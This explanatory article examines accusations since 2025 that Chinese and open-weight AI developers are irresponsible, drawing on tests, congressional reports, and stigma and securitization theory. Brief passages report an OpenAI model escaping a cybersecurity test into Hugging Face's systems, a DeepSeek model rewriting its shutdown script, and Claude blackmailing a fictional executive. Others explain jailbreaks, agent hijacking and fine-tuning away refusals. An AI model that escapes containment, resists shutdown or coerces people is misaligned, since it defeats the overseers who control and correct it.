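# The portrayal of open-weight and Chinese AI developers as irresponsible

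## Open-weight models, the companies that make them, and the dispute since 2025

Since January 2025, American AI companies, officials and researchers have accused Chinese AI developers of recklessness, along with other companies that let anyone download their models. The complaints include weak protection against misuse, copying American technology and spreading hacking tools. Critics answer that the accusation protects the leading American companies from cheaper rivals, and that those companies are rarely called reckless when their own systems fail. Much of the dispute is about whether a developer publishes its model's weights.

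### Weights, open and closed

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well, and the model's abilities depend on them. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model at the centre of the dispute in 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further without its developer's permission.

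The developer of an open-weight model posts the model's weights online, most often through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and datasets. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers. Users reach it through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), so the company can monitor what they do, cut them off and change the safeguards overnight. In the September 2026 Scientific American article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall traces much of the disagreement to this difference in control.

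Journalists and politicians often call open-weight models "open source". Strictly, open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable instructions that let anyone study and rebuild the program. Weights alone let people run and alter a model but reveal little about how its developer made it. To learn that, people would need the training data and training code, which, as Hall points out, developers don't usually release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, treats open weights as a separate category in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A few developers release more than weights. Ai2 (2026), an American nonprofit institute, also publishes its training data.

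Nobody can recall published weights, because deleting the original does not affect the copies people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products with no sign of its origin.

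Safeguards are weaker in an open-weight model because anyone who can train the model further can also train away its refusals. The committee estimated that this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for one recent Chinese model. Both properties come from publication itself, as do the benefits, and all of them apply to American and Chinese open-weight models alike. Hugging Face (2026), whose business depends on open models, stresses that governments and public institutions can adapt them to local data under their own laws, without relying on a foreign cloud service.

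### Safeguards and the ways around them

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring means looking for suspicious accounts. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with downloaded weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to add filters and monitoring.

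A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Closed models can be jailbroken too, but their developers can fix the weakness on the server for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it read email, open web pages or run code. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it does what the attacker wants, such as sending out private files. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still be easy to hijack, so testers measure the two separately.

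In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a second model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which the competitor's terms of service may forbid.

### The companies and the government testers

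Twelve developers appear most often in the dispute. In the table, "established" marks the leading Western companies and "challenger" marks competitors that trail them.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Weights | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Open | Challenger |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | Open | Challenger |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open | Challenger |
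| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Open for more than 460 models | Challenger |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M series | Open, after an earlier preference for closed | Challenger |
| StepFun | China | Step | Open for some models | Challenger |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral, Mixtral | Open for some models | Challenger |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Open for Llama | Challenger |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Closed, except some older versions | Challenger |
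| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed, except GPT-OSS | Established |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed | Established |
| Google DeepMind | United States (Google), based in London | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed, Gemma open | Established |

Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) explains. American officials often use the older name, Zhipu. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a licence.

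DeepSeek is Chinese, a challenger and a developer of open-weight models, and in everyday argument people often treat these labels as interchangeable, though they cover different groups of companies. MiniMax and the search company Baidu, both Chinese, favoured closed models until 2025. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than a hundred the following year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, as well as Meta, Google and OpenAI, among American developers of open-weight models. xAI is a challenger too, but it is not Chinese and its newest models are not open. Complaints about removable safeguards therefore also apply to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and Mistral and Meta fall outside complaints about Chinese state influence.

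Two government bodies supply much of the evidence that does not come from the accusers or the accused. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. Neither sells AI, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which keeps the Entity List and so acts against some of the companies whose models CAISI tests.

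UK AISI and CAISI sometimes work together. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, before the planned release of the weights. A model can therefore launch before its weights are public, which may give outsiders a short period to test it before publication becomes final.

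Much of the testers' work measures how far models are behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. A close follower is a developer whose models reach a given ability some months after the frontier does, and that delay is its capability lag. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks for the best open-weight model it had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026).

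### From DeepSeek-R1 to the congressional report

The dispute began in January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Later that month, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and the US Navy told its members to avoid the service, according to Meyer's *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (2025). Australia, Taiwan, Japan and others then restricted government use, according to the Internet Governance Project's *The Frontier Illusion*, which argued at the time that Western governments were overestimating the immediate threat. In late July 2025, Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models the same month, sending letters that the House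 Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) cites as the start of the investigation. On June 16, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated as probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. During the summer, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in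 open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees published their report on November 20, 2026.

### How widely people use Chinese open models

Lambert and Brand found that France's Mistral dominated open-model downloads after ChatGPT's release, followed by Meta with Llama 3, and that Chinese developers took the lead only in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models.

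Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, which leaves roughly 200 million for all other Chinese developers combined, less than half of the total for Meta's Llama. About three-quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than GLM-5.3. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people run the powerful models that worry officials. Automated systems also inflate the figures by downloading the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds a single download.

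Qwen's lead has since grown. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its platform in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Alibaba reports more than 3 billion, which eWeek described as a cumulative total across platforms and Fortune (2026) as the total for six months. Because of this discrepancy, Hugging Face's count is safer to use.

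OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to many models, tracks actual use by counting tokens, the word fragments that models process. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of its nine most-used models in the week to November 22, 2026 were Chinese. They handled 111 trillion tokens, about 53% of the platform's traffic, while the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine. DeepSeek now leads by a wide margin, with one model processing 65 trillion tokens that week.

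OpenRouter's figures leave out the developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, where established companies do much of their business. Token counts also don't show how much customers spend, and customers still pay the established companies for much of their most valuable work. In software implementation, the largest spending category on OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, an article on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn.

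Price explains much of the rest. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which Chinese developers attract users by publishing their weights and charging far less than foreign competitors. Those users' work improves the models, which attracts more users. The House committees see the same facts as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Even so, American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, use Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and programming, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

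With customers like these at stake, a developer's reputation for irresponsibility is worth a lot of money to its competitors, whether or not the developer has earned it. Chinese, open-weight and challenger companies overlap only partly, which makes it possible to check whether critics blame developers for what they do or for who they are. OpenAI and Google also publish weights, and Z.ai has held a model back for safety testing. The charge of irresponsibility is about safety only if critics judge such acts by the same standard, whatever the company's name or nationality.

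## What it means to call an AI developer irresponsible

People who call an AI developer irresponsible may mean that its model helps with dangerous requests, that it copied a competitor's work or that it answers to a government they distrust. Early in 2025, *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a short essay by Pearl, Brock and Kumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, combined several such complaints. It objected to DeepSeek's weak safeguards, its release of downloadable models, its storage of user data in China and the Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and called the result China's "irresponsible development of AI". Each complaint needs its own evidence, and several would be just as serious if they applied to an American company.

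### Seven charges under one word

In the table, safety means protecting people in general from harm, whether someone misuses a model or the model malfunctions. Security means protecting a country's or a customer's systems and secrets from an adversary. Loyalty is about whose interests the developer serves. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer commits to testing for dangerous abilities and explains how it will respond if it finds them.

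| Charge | Main concern | If an American company did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | Safety | Applies equally |
| Releasing weights that nobody can recall | Safety | Applies equally |
| Publishing no safety framework or test results | Safety | Applies equally |
| Copying other companies' models | Fair competition, and security if copying offsets export controls | The competition complaint applies equally |
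| Exposing user data | Security | Applies to careless storage, but not to access by Chinese intelligence |
| State censorship | Loyalty | Applies to political bias, but not to Chinese censorship rules |
| Serving a hostile government | Loyalty | Does not apply from Washington's point of view |

American companies also serve a government. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House Select Committee on China in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that all 18 US intelligence agencies were using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model that refuses less often when working with classified material. He presented this as a service to the country. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that Claude reportedly helped the US military choose targets in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. A Chinese official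 could call that serving a hostile government. Remler would answer that American companies work under the rule of law, while no Chinese company can refuse the Communist Party. That difference is real, but it is between the governments rather than the developers.

The complaint about missing test results also applies to some American companies. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers on whether they had measured how much their models help people plan a biological attack. Anthropic had run such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with only basic internet resources and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute found no such trial at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or at DeepSeek or Zhipu. This is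 only one kind of test, however, and Clark told the committee that every leading American laboratory had at least published a testing policy and that DeepSeek had not.

### The argument in premises

As a claim about blame, each charge relies on the same argument:

1. The developer does X.
2. X raises the risk of serious harm.
3. A responsible developer could avoid X.
4. So the developer is blameworthy.

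The second premise is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. A model that repeats what any textbook contains adds little, however readily it answers. The argument also depends on two assumptions, that the developer could have foreseen the harm and that the benefits of X did not justify the risk. The second matters most for open weights, because a developer can always choose not to publish them but would then give up the research and local control that publication allows.

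### Amodei's interview on DeepSeek

The charge of weak safeguards became prominent in February 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an interview to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with DeepSeek's. Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

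Amodei did not name the DeepSeek model, say how many questions Anthropic had asked or give a score for any model. The complaint about missing blocks concerns whether the model would answer, and he did not say whether its answers were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon. Listeners therefore could not tell how far DeepSeek was behind other companies or how much that mattered.

Clark gave figures four months later, for a newer version of DeepSeek's model, R1-0528. Anthropic had asked it 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. DeepSeek's model was clearly more permissive, but Claude also failed to refuse about half of the questions. Clark did not say whether the filters normally used with Claude were running during the test. CSIS had made the contrast with American models look much larger by misreading a separate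 test by Cisco, a maker of network equipment. CSIS reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts, but 86% had actually got through.

The danger also depends on a model's ability, and there the order was reversed. In a set of tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. The one exception was the hardest questions in another bioweapons test, on which DeepSeek's models beat the newest Claude models. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic's written answers to Congress that September, concluded that the R1 models lacked abilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

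Amodei had said much the same in the second half of the February interview: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might be later that year or the next, and advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously. The test therefore supports the first premise, that DeepSeek's model had weak safeguards. It also supports the third, since Anthropic had shown that a developer could train a model to refuse more often. It doesn't support the second, which Amodei's own statement gives reason to doubt. The argument still works as a warning about future models, and that warning has become more urgent. A researcher who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities has since argued in Lawfare that people can no longer count on AI being too weak to cause extreme harm. If a developer released a much stronger model with the same safeguards today, its decision would be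 harder to defend.

#### Openness as a red herring

Amodei did not blame DeepSeek for publishing its weights. He called the availability of weights "mostly — not entirely, but mostly — a red herring" in an exchange about prices and competition, where he argued that customers care about how good a model is. He then made the same point more cautiously about security, saying that a weak model is no cause for concern whether it is open or closed, but that a very powerful American one should not reach China through either theft or publication.

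Amodei returned to the subject in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted talk of banning Chinese open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression, and he considered open weights irrelevant to that danger. But he also wrote that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open models or "monitor their usage", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*.

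The two statements are compatible if publishing a model's weights is irresponsible only when the model is powerful enough to be dangerous. On that view, anyone who calls a release irresponsible has to show that the model is that powerful.

Instead of a ban on open-weight models, Amodei wanted export controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation and mandatory safety testing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). Only the testing would distinguish a careful Chinese developer from a careless one. Amodei denied that Anthropic was trying to shield its closed-model business from competition (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). But *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, attributed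 his later warnings about China to that motive.

#### How a lead is supposed to buy time

Amodei argued for export controls on the grounds that a lead over China would give American companies time to be careful. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, which he thought was the largest lead it could achieve, its companies could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be in front. Congress can bind all American companies with one law, but nothing similar binds both American and Chinese companies. Export controls appealed to him because they would widen the gap without requiring American companies to speed up. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

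The argument depends on the lead being long enough and on companies using it for safety. The lead has been much shorter than two years. Clark wrote that R1 temporarily cut it from 18 months to six. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. If the United States led by six months, a six-month pause would erase its lead.

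There is some evidence that companies do use the time. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

Even if the plan works, it gives no grounds for calling a Chinese developer irresponsible. In this argument, the problem is DeepSeek's competence, which would shorten the American lead just as much if the company tested its models perfectly. When Amodei mentioned companies "behaving irresponsibly" in the interview, he was describing a Western industry in which one company sets a good example and regulators can act against the rest.

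### Where the other charges fall short

Published weights can't be recalled, but whether releasing them risks serious harm depends on the model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives an example from the West. After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was withdrawn, but copies still circulate. This is strong evidence that publishing weights can make a harm permanent, but it doesn't establish that every open-weight model carries a serious risk of harm.

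*The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, was mainly about missing test results. DeepSeek had published its V3.2 model in late 2025 without mentioning any safety tests, and the article called skipping them "an extremely irresponsible decision" if that was what had happened. It acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without saying so, and that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous. But it argued that models will cross a dangerous threshold at some point, and that a developer that does not test will publish the weights without noticing. This is a good reason to test even weak models. The claim that DeepSeek skipped the tests is less well supported, because a company that publishes no results may still have run them.

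The charge that DeepSeek has no safety framework is out of date. In September 2025, Clark wrote that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to "the basics of responsible model development", but on December 3, 2026, the company published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, an ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model that matches or beats the strongest open one in any of these areas. DeepSeek will also test models without its server-side filters before publishing weights. But according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it has set no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses. Outsiders still cannot check its judgement, and 刘 doubts that companies will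 keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

Whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models was in dispute from the start. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence and could not say whether the claim was accurate. Even if DeepSeek did break OpenAI's terms of service, that would endanger the public only if the copy also gained dangerous abilities and lacked the original's protections.

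The complaint about user data has better support. CSIS noted that under DeepSeek's own privacy policy, user data is stored in China and subject to Chinese law, and that its login page contained code linked to China Mobile, a company banned in the United States. These facts show that the Chinese state could obtain the data, but not that it has. The complaint also conflicts with the one about open weights. People who run the model on their own computers send nothing to China, so publishing the weights lets users avoid this risk. Remler accepts this but objects that a local copy still carries the Chinese Communist Party's ideology and is unusually easy to hijack.

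Censorship is well documented too. When Anthropic had R1-0528 moderate content, the model's decisions reflected known Chinese restrictions. The R1 models also judged posts more harshly if they criticised human rights abuses by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. But Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values", as Remler notes, so a company that removed the bias from its Chinese service would break the law. The third premise is therefore doubtful unless the accuser can show that the company had a choice, for example in versions it offers abroad.

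The charge of serving a hostile government faces the same difficulty to a greater degree, because the accusers themselves say that companies have no choice. Clark told Congress that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. Remler considers the largest risks "products of the political system". If both are right, foreign governments may have good reason to avoid Chinese models, but the blame belongs to the Chinese state. The claim that a company serves the government also needs evidence, since a law that could compel it to help does not show that it has done so.

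### Reckless developers, unsafe models and untrustworthy jurisdictions

A reckless developer takes serious risks knowingly, or without bothering to check for them. An unsafe model is likely to cause serious harm in use, however careful its developer was. An untrustworthy jurisdiction is a country whose government could force a company to act against its users or other countries.

Suppose companies in Toronto, San Jose and Shenzhen each publish the weights of a new model. The Toronto company runs no tests, and by luck its model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon. The San Jose company tests for six months with outside experts, but they all miss a flaw that lets users get reliable instructions for making a pathogen. The Shenzhen company tests just as thoroughly and its model has no such flaw, but Chinese intelligence could demand the company's help.

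Only the Toronto company is reckless, although its model harms nobody. The San Jose company released the only unsafe model, and did so from a country that American officials trust. A law requiring safety tests would change the Toronto company's behaviour but would not fix the flaw in the San Jose company's model, which passed every test. American agencies could reasonably keep secret documents off the Shenzhen company's servers without accusing its engineers of carelessness.

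A model's safety can also depend on how people run it. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reported. The weights were the same in both cases.

Accusers often move from one of these claims to another. Clark told the House committee that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in an experiment, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. This was evidence that models were unsafe, including American ones. Clark still concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", without describing how any Chinese developer had handled the problem. Transformer went from DeepSeek's missing test results to the possibility that China as a whole "can't be trusted to act responsibly", and took this to strengthen the case for export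 controls. Those controls would also restrict Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot, and DeepSeek's silence about V3.2 is not evidence of how carefully those companies test their models.

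## Stigma and securitization as explanations of the label

Critics who conclude from one company's missing test results that China as a whole is untrustworthy may be reasoning fairly from Chinese law, or they may be treating the company's nationality as a fault in itself. Two theories from international relations describe how such accusations work. Stigma theory explains how a discrediting label comes to cover a whole actor, not just one act. Securitization theory explains how officials come to treat an issue as a threat grave enough to justify measures they could not otherwise take.

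Stigma and securitization can each occur without the other. Governments can shun a country without declaring an emergency, and they can declare an emergency over a naturally occurring virus. Neither theory shows whether an accusation is true. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) includes among its examples both global warming, which is real, and the false claim that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready to use.

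### How a stigma works

The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the modern concept of stigma in a 1963 book about people whom others avoid or look down on. In his sense, a stigma is a deeply discrediting attribute that clashes with what others expect of that type of person. He thought a stigma based on an attribute, such as nationality, was harder to change than one based on behaviour.

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applied the idea to states. In Adler-Nissen's account, people single out a difference, connect it to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and deny the labelled party status or opportunities. In the AI dispute, they might single out a model as Chinese, assume that Chinese companies steal technology, divide AI into a trusted and an untrusted camp, and refuse to buy from the untrusted one. A label can have effects without amounting to full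 stigmatization, which for Adler-Nissen also requires loss of status and discrimination. The Corruption Perceptions Index, for example, ranks countries by how corrupt they seem and even influences development aid.

Adler-Nissen argues that countries stigmatize others partly because they are unsure which rules hold international society together, and condemning an outsider helps them decide what counts as normal. AI companies face a similar uncertainty, since nobody has settled how much testing a new model needs. If her argument applies to AI, we would expect outsiders to be judged harshly even while the established companies disagree among themselves.

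States respond to stigma in three ways. One is to recognise it, as West Germany did after the Second World War. Its leaders tied the country to Western institutions, and from the 1980s German politicians and intellectuals confronted the Nazi past in public. By 2007, when Poland's prime minister brought up Nazi killings in an argument about European Union votes, other governments treated Poland as the offender.

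When the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 EU members froze bilateral relations, and some leaders refused to stand next to the Austrian chancellor for a group photograph. Austria's government rejected this stigma. It agreed that extremism was unacceptable but denied that the description applied to it. A three-member committee then reported that Austria was committed to European values and that the sanctions had strengthened the Freedom Party. The other governments lifted the sanctions after seven months, while the party was still in office.

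Cuba turned its exclusion into a source of pride, a response that Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatization. When this response succeeds, other countries begin to see the accuser as the offender. She reads Barack Obama's softening of sanctions in 2009 as a sign that the American campaign had backfired. People's Daily Online attempted the same reversal in the article that attributed Anthropic's warnings about China to commercial interests.

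Ayşe Zarakol, whose 2011 book Adler-Nissen summarises, studied Turkey, Japan and Russia, which joined a Western-dominated order late. Its established members called them backward, and their own elites came to believe it. After defeat by the West, all three adopted policies that signalled acceptance of the judgement. In *What made the modern world hang together* (2014), Zarakol argued that governments sometimes internalise a norm but outwardly reject it because they are so conscious of where it came from. A Chinese developer might likewise agree that it should test for biological risks and still refuse to sign a commitment that American competitors had written. Outsiders could easily mistake that refusal for carelessness.

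These theories fit companies less well than states, because a company can leave a hostile market and sell elsewhere, while a state can't leave the international system. A company's products can also succeed where the company itself is unwelcome. Chinese models lead in traffic on OpenRouter, so any stigma has affected governments far more than the software developers who choose models there.

### Selective taboos

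A selective taboo condemns some actors for conduct it excuses in others. In the best-known account, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in 1999 that Western opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons assumed that "we" are responsible and "they" are unstable, as the foreign policy magazine Inkstick recounts. In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), Gusterson found this assumption among both hawks and supporters of disarmament. Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, thought the real danger came from "some miserable Third World country". Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked for disarmament for decades, wanted "more responsible countries" to keep nuclear weapons to deter such states.

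Gusterson checked whether the usual reasons for this view also applied to the West. Commentators had said that India was too poor to spend money on bombs. But India spent 2.8% of its national product on its military when the United States spent 4%, and the United States had borrowed to finance its military budget for most of the previous 25 years. Others argued that India and Pakistan would have dangerously little warning of an attack, while American and Soviet missiles took more than half an hour to arrive. Gusterson replied that only land-based intercontinental missiles took that long. Submarines could fire from just off an enemy's coast, and the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey were close to Soviet territory.

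Governments and their safeguards do differ, however. One nuclear state may have firm civilian control, locks that prevent unauthorised use and a press that reports accidents, while another has none of these. Remler makes this kind of argument by appealing to the rule of law in defence of American AI companies. Gusterson's comparisons don't refute it, because they show only that particular reasons apply to both sides, not that all owners are equally safe. But they do mean that anyone who defends unequal treatment has to name a safeguard and show that one side has it and the other lacks it, since calling the other side less responsible only restates the conclusion.

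The nuclear comparison also does not fit China well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 recognises China as one of five nuclear powers. The treaty divides countries by whether they already had the bomb rather than by whether they are Western. Israel, India and Pakistan have refused to sign the treaty, which critics call a system of "nuclear apartheid".

Some taboos bind the powerful. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) studied the taboo on using, rather than owning, nuclear weapons. She found that using them on the battlefield in limited wars, which some American decision-makers had once thought plausible, had become practically unthinkable. A taboo on reckless AI development would resemble the nuclear taboo if it restrained OpenAI and Anthropic as firmly as it restrained DeepSeek.

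### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They define securitization as a process in which a speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to something and so wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, E-International Relations). The threatened thing, which they call the referent object, can be a nation, an economy or a way of life. An analyst therefore has to identify the speaker, the threat, the referent object, the audience and the exceptional measure.

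A speech that presents something as a threat is an attempt at securitization, which scholars call a securitizing move, and it succeeds if the audience accepts it. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka consider the audience one of the least developed parts of the original theory, which leaves unclear who has to agree and how an observer could tell that they have. A change in policy might be a sign of acceptance, but policies can change a little or a lot. Different audiences may also disagree. Tony Blair won Parliament's formal support for invading Iraq in 2003 but never won over British public opinion.

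Thierry Balzacq, who co-wrote the review, has also proposed a definition that gives more weight to context. In his account, speakers persuade through metaphors, stereotypes, analogies and policy tools that already mean something to their audience. The policy they seek is designed to block the specific threat and need not break any ordinary rule. Context mattered in DeepSeek's case. China claims Taiwan as its territory and threatens it militarily, so a Taiwanese official who hears that an app sends data to China needs little persuading. The same fact might cause much less alarm in a country without such a dispute with Beijing.

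### The first reaction to DeepSeek

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP on April 16, 2025, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". Its executive summary contains most of what securitization theory requires.

| Element | In the committee's report |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The committee, under Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi |
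| Threat | DeepSeek, and behind it the Chinese Communist Party |
| Threatened object | American security, users' data and technological leadership |
| Audience | Congress, federal agencies and the public |
| Measures sought | Stronger export controls and preparation for surprises in advanced AI |

The committee stated as fact that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that its answers followed Party propaganda as Chinese law required. It was less certain about other charges, calling unlawful distillation "highly likely" and writing that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips. The majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented the distillation charge as established fact, while the minority's release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar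 Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept it as a likelihood. The report's summary opened with an American AI executive's claim that the US lead was closer to three months than 18. It did not name the executive, so readers could not tell whether the executive's company competed with DeepSeek.

The report was a securitizing move, but the measures it sought were not very exceptional. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), they included more money for the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, rewards for people who report violations, and closer monitoring of Chinese progress. Congress routinely funds agencies and strengthens existing rules. Securitization theory also requires an existential threat, and the report's word, "profound", is somewhat weaker.

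Stigma theory explains the wording better. The report's subtitle described DeepSeek as the Party's "latest tool", and the summary attributed the company's development to "common" Party tactics. This language presented one company's conduct as typical of Chinese actors. But the committee also made specific claims about data, censorship and chips, which evidence can confirm or refute regardless of the wording.

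#### Privacy enforcement in Italy and South Korea

Some of the restrictions outside Washington were ordinary enforcement of privacy law. On January 30, 2025, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It had asked the company for information and found the answer entirely unsatisfactory, according to the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator disagreed and opened an investigation. Although the order was urgent, it was based on a general law and on what the company had said and done.

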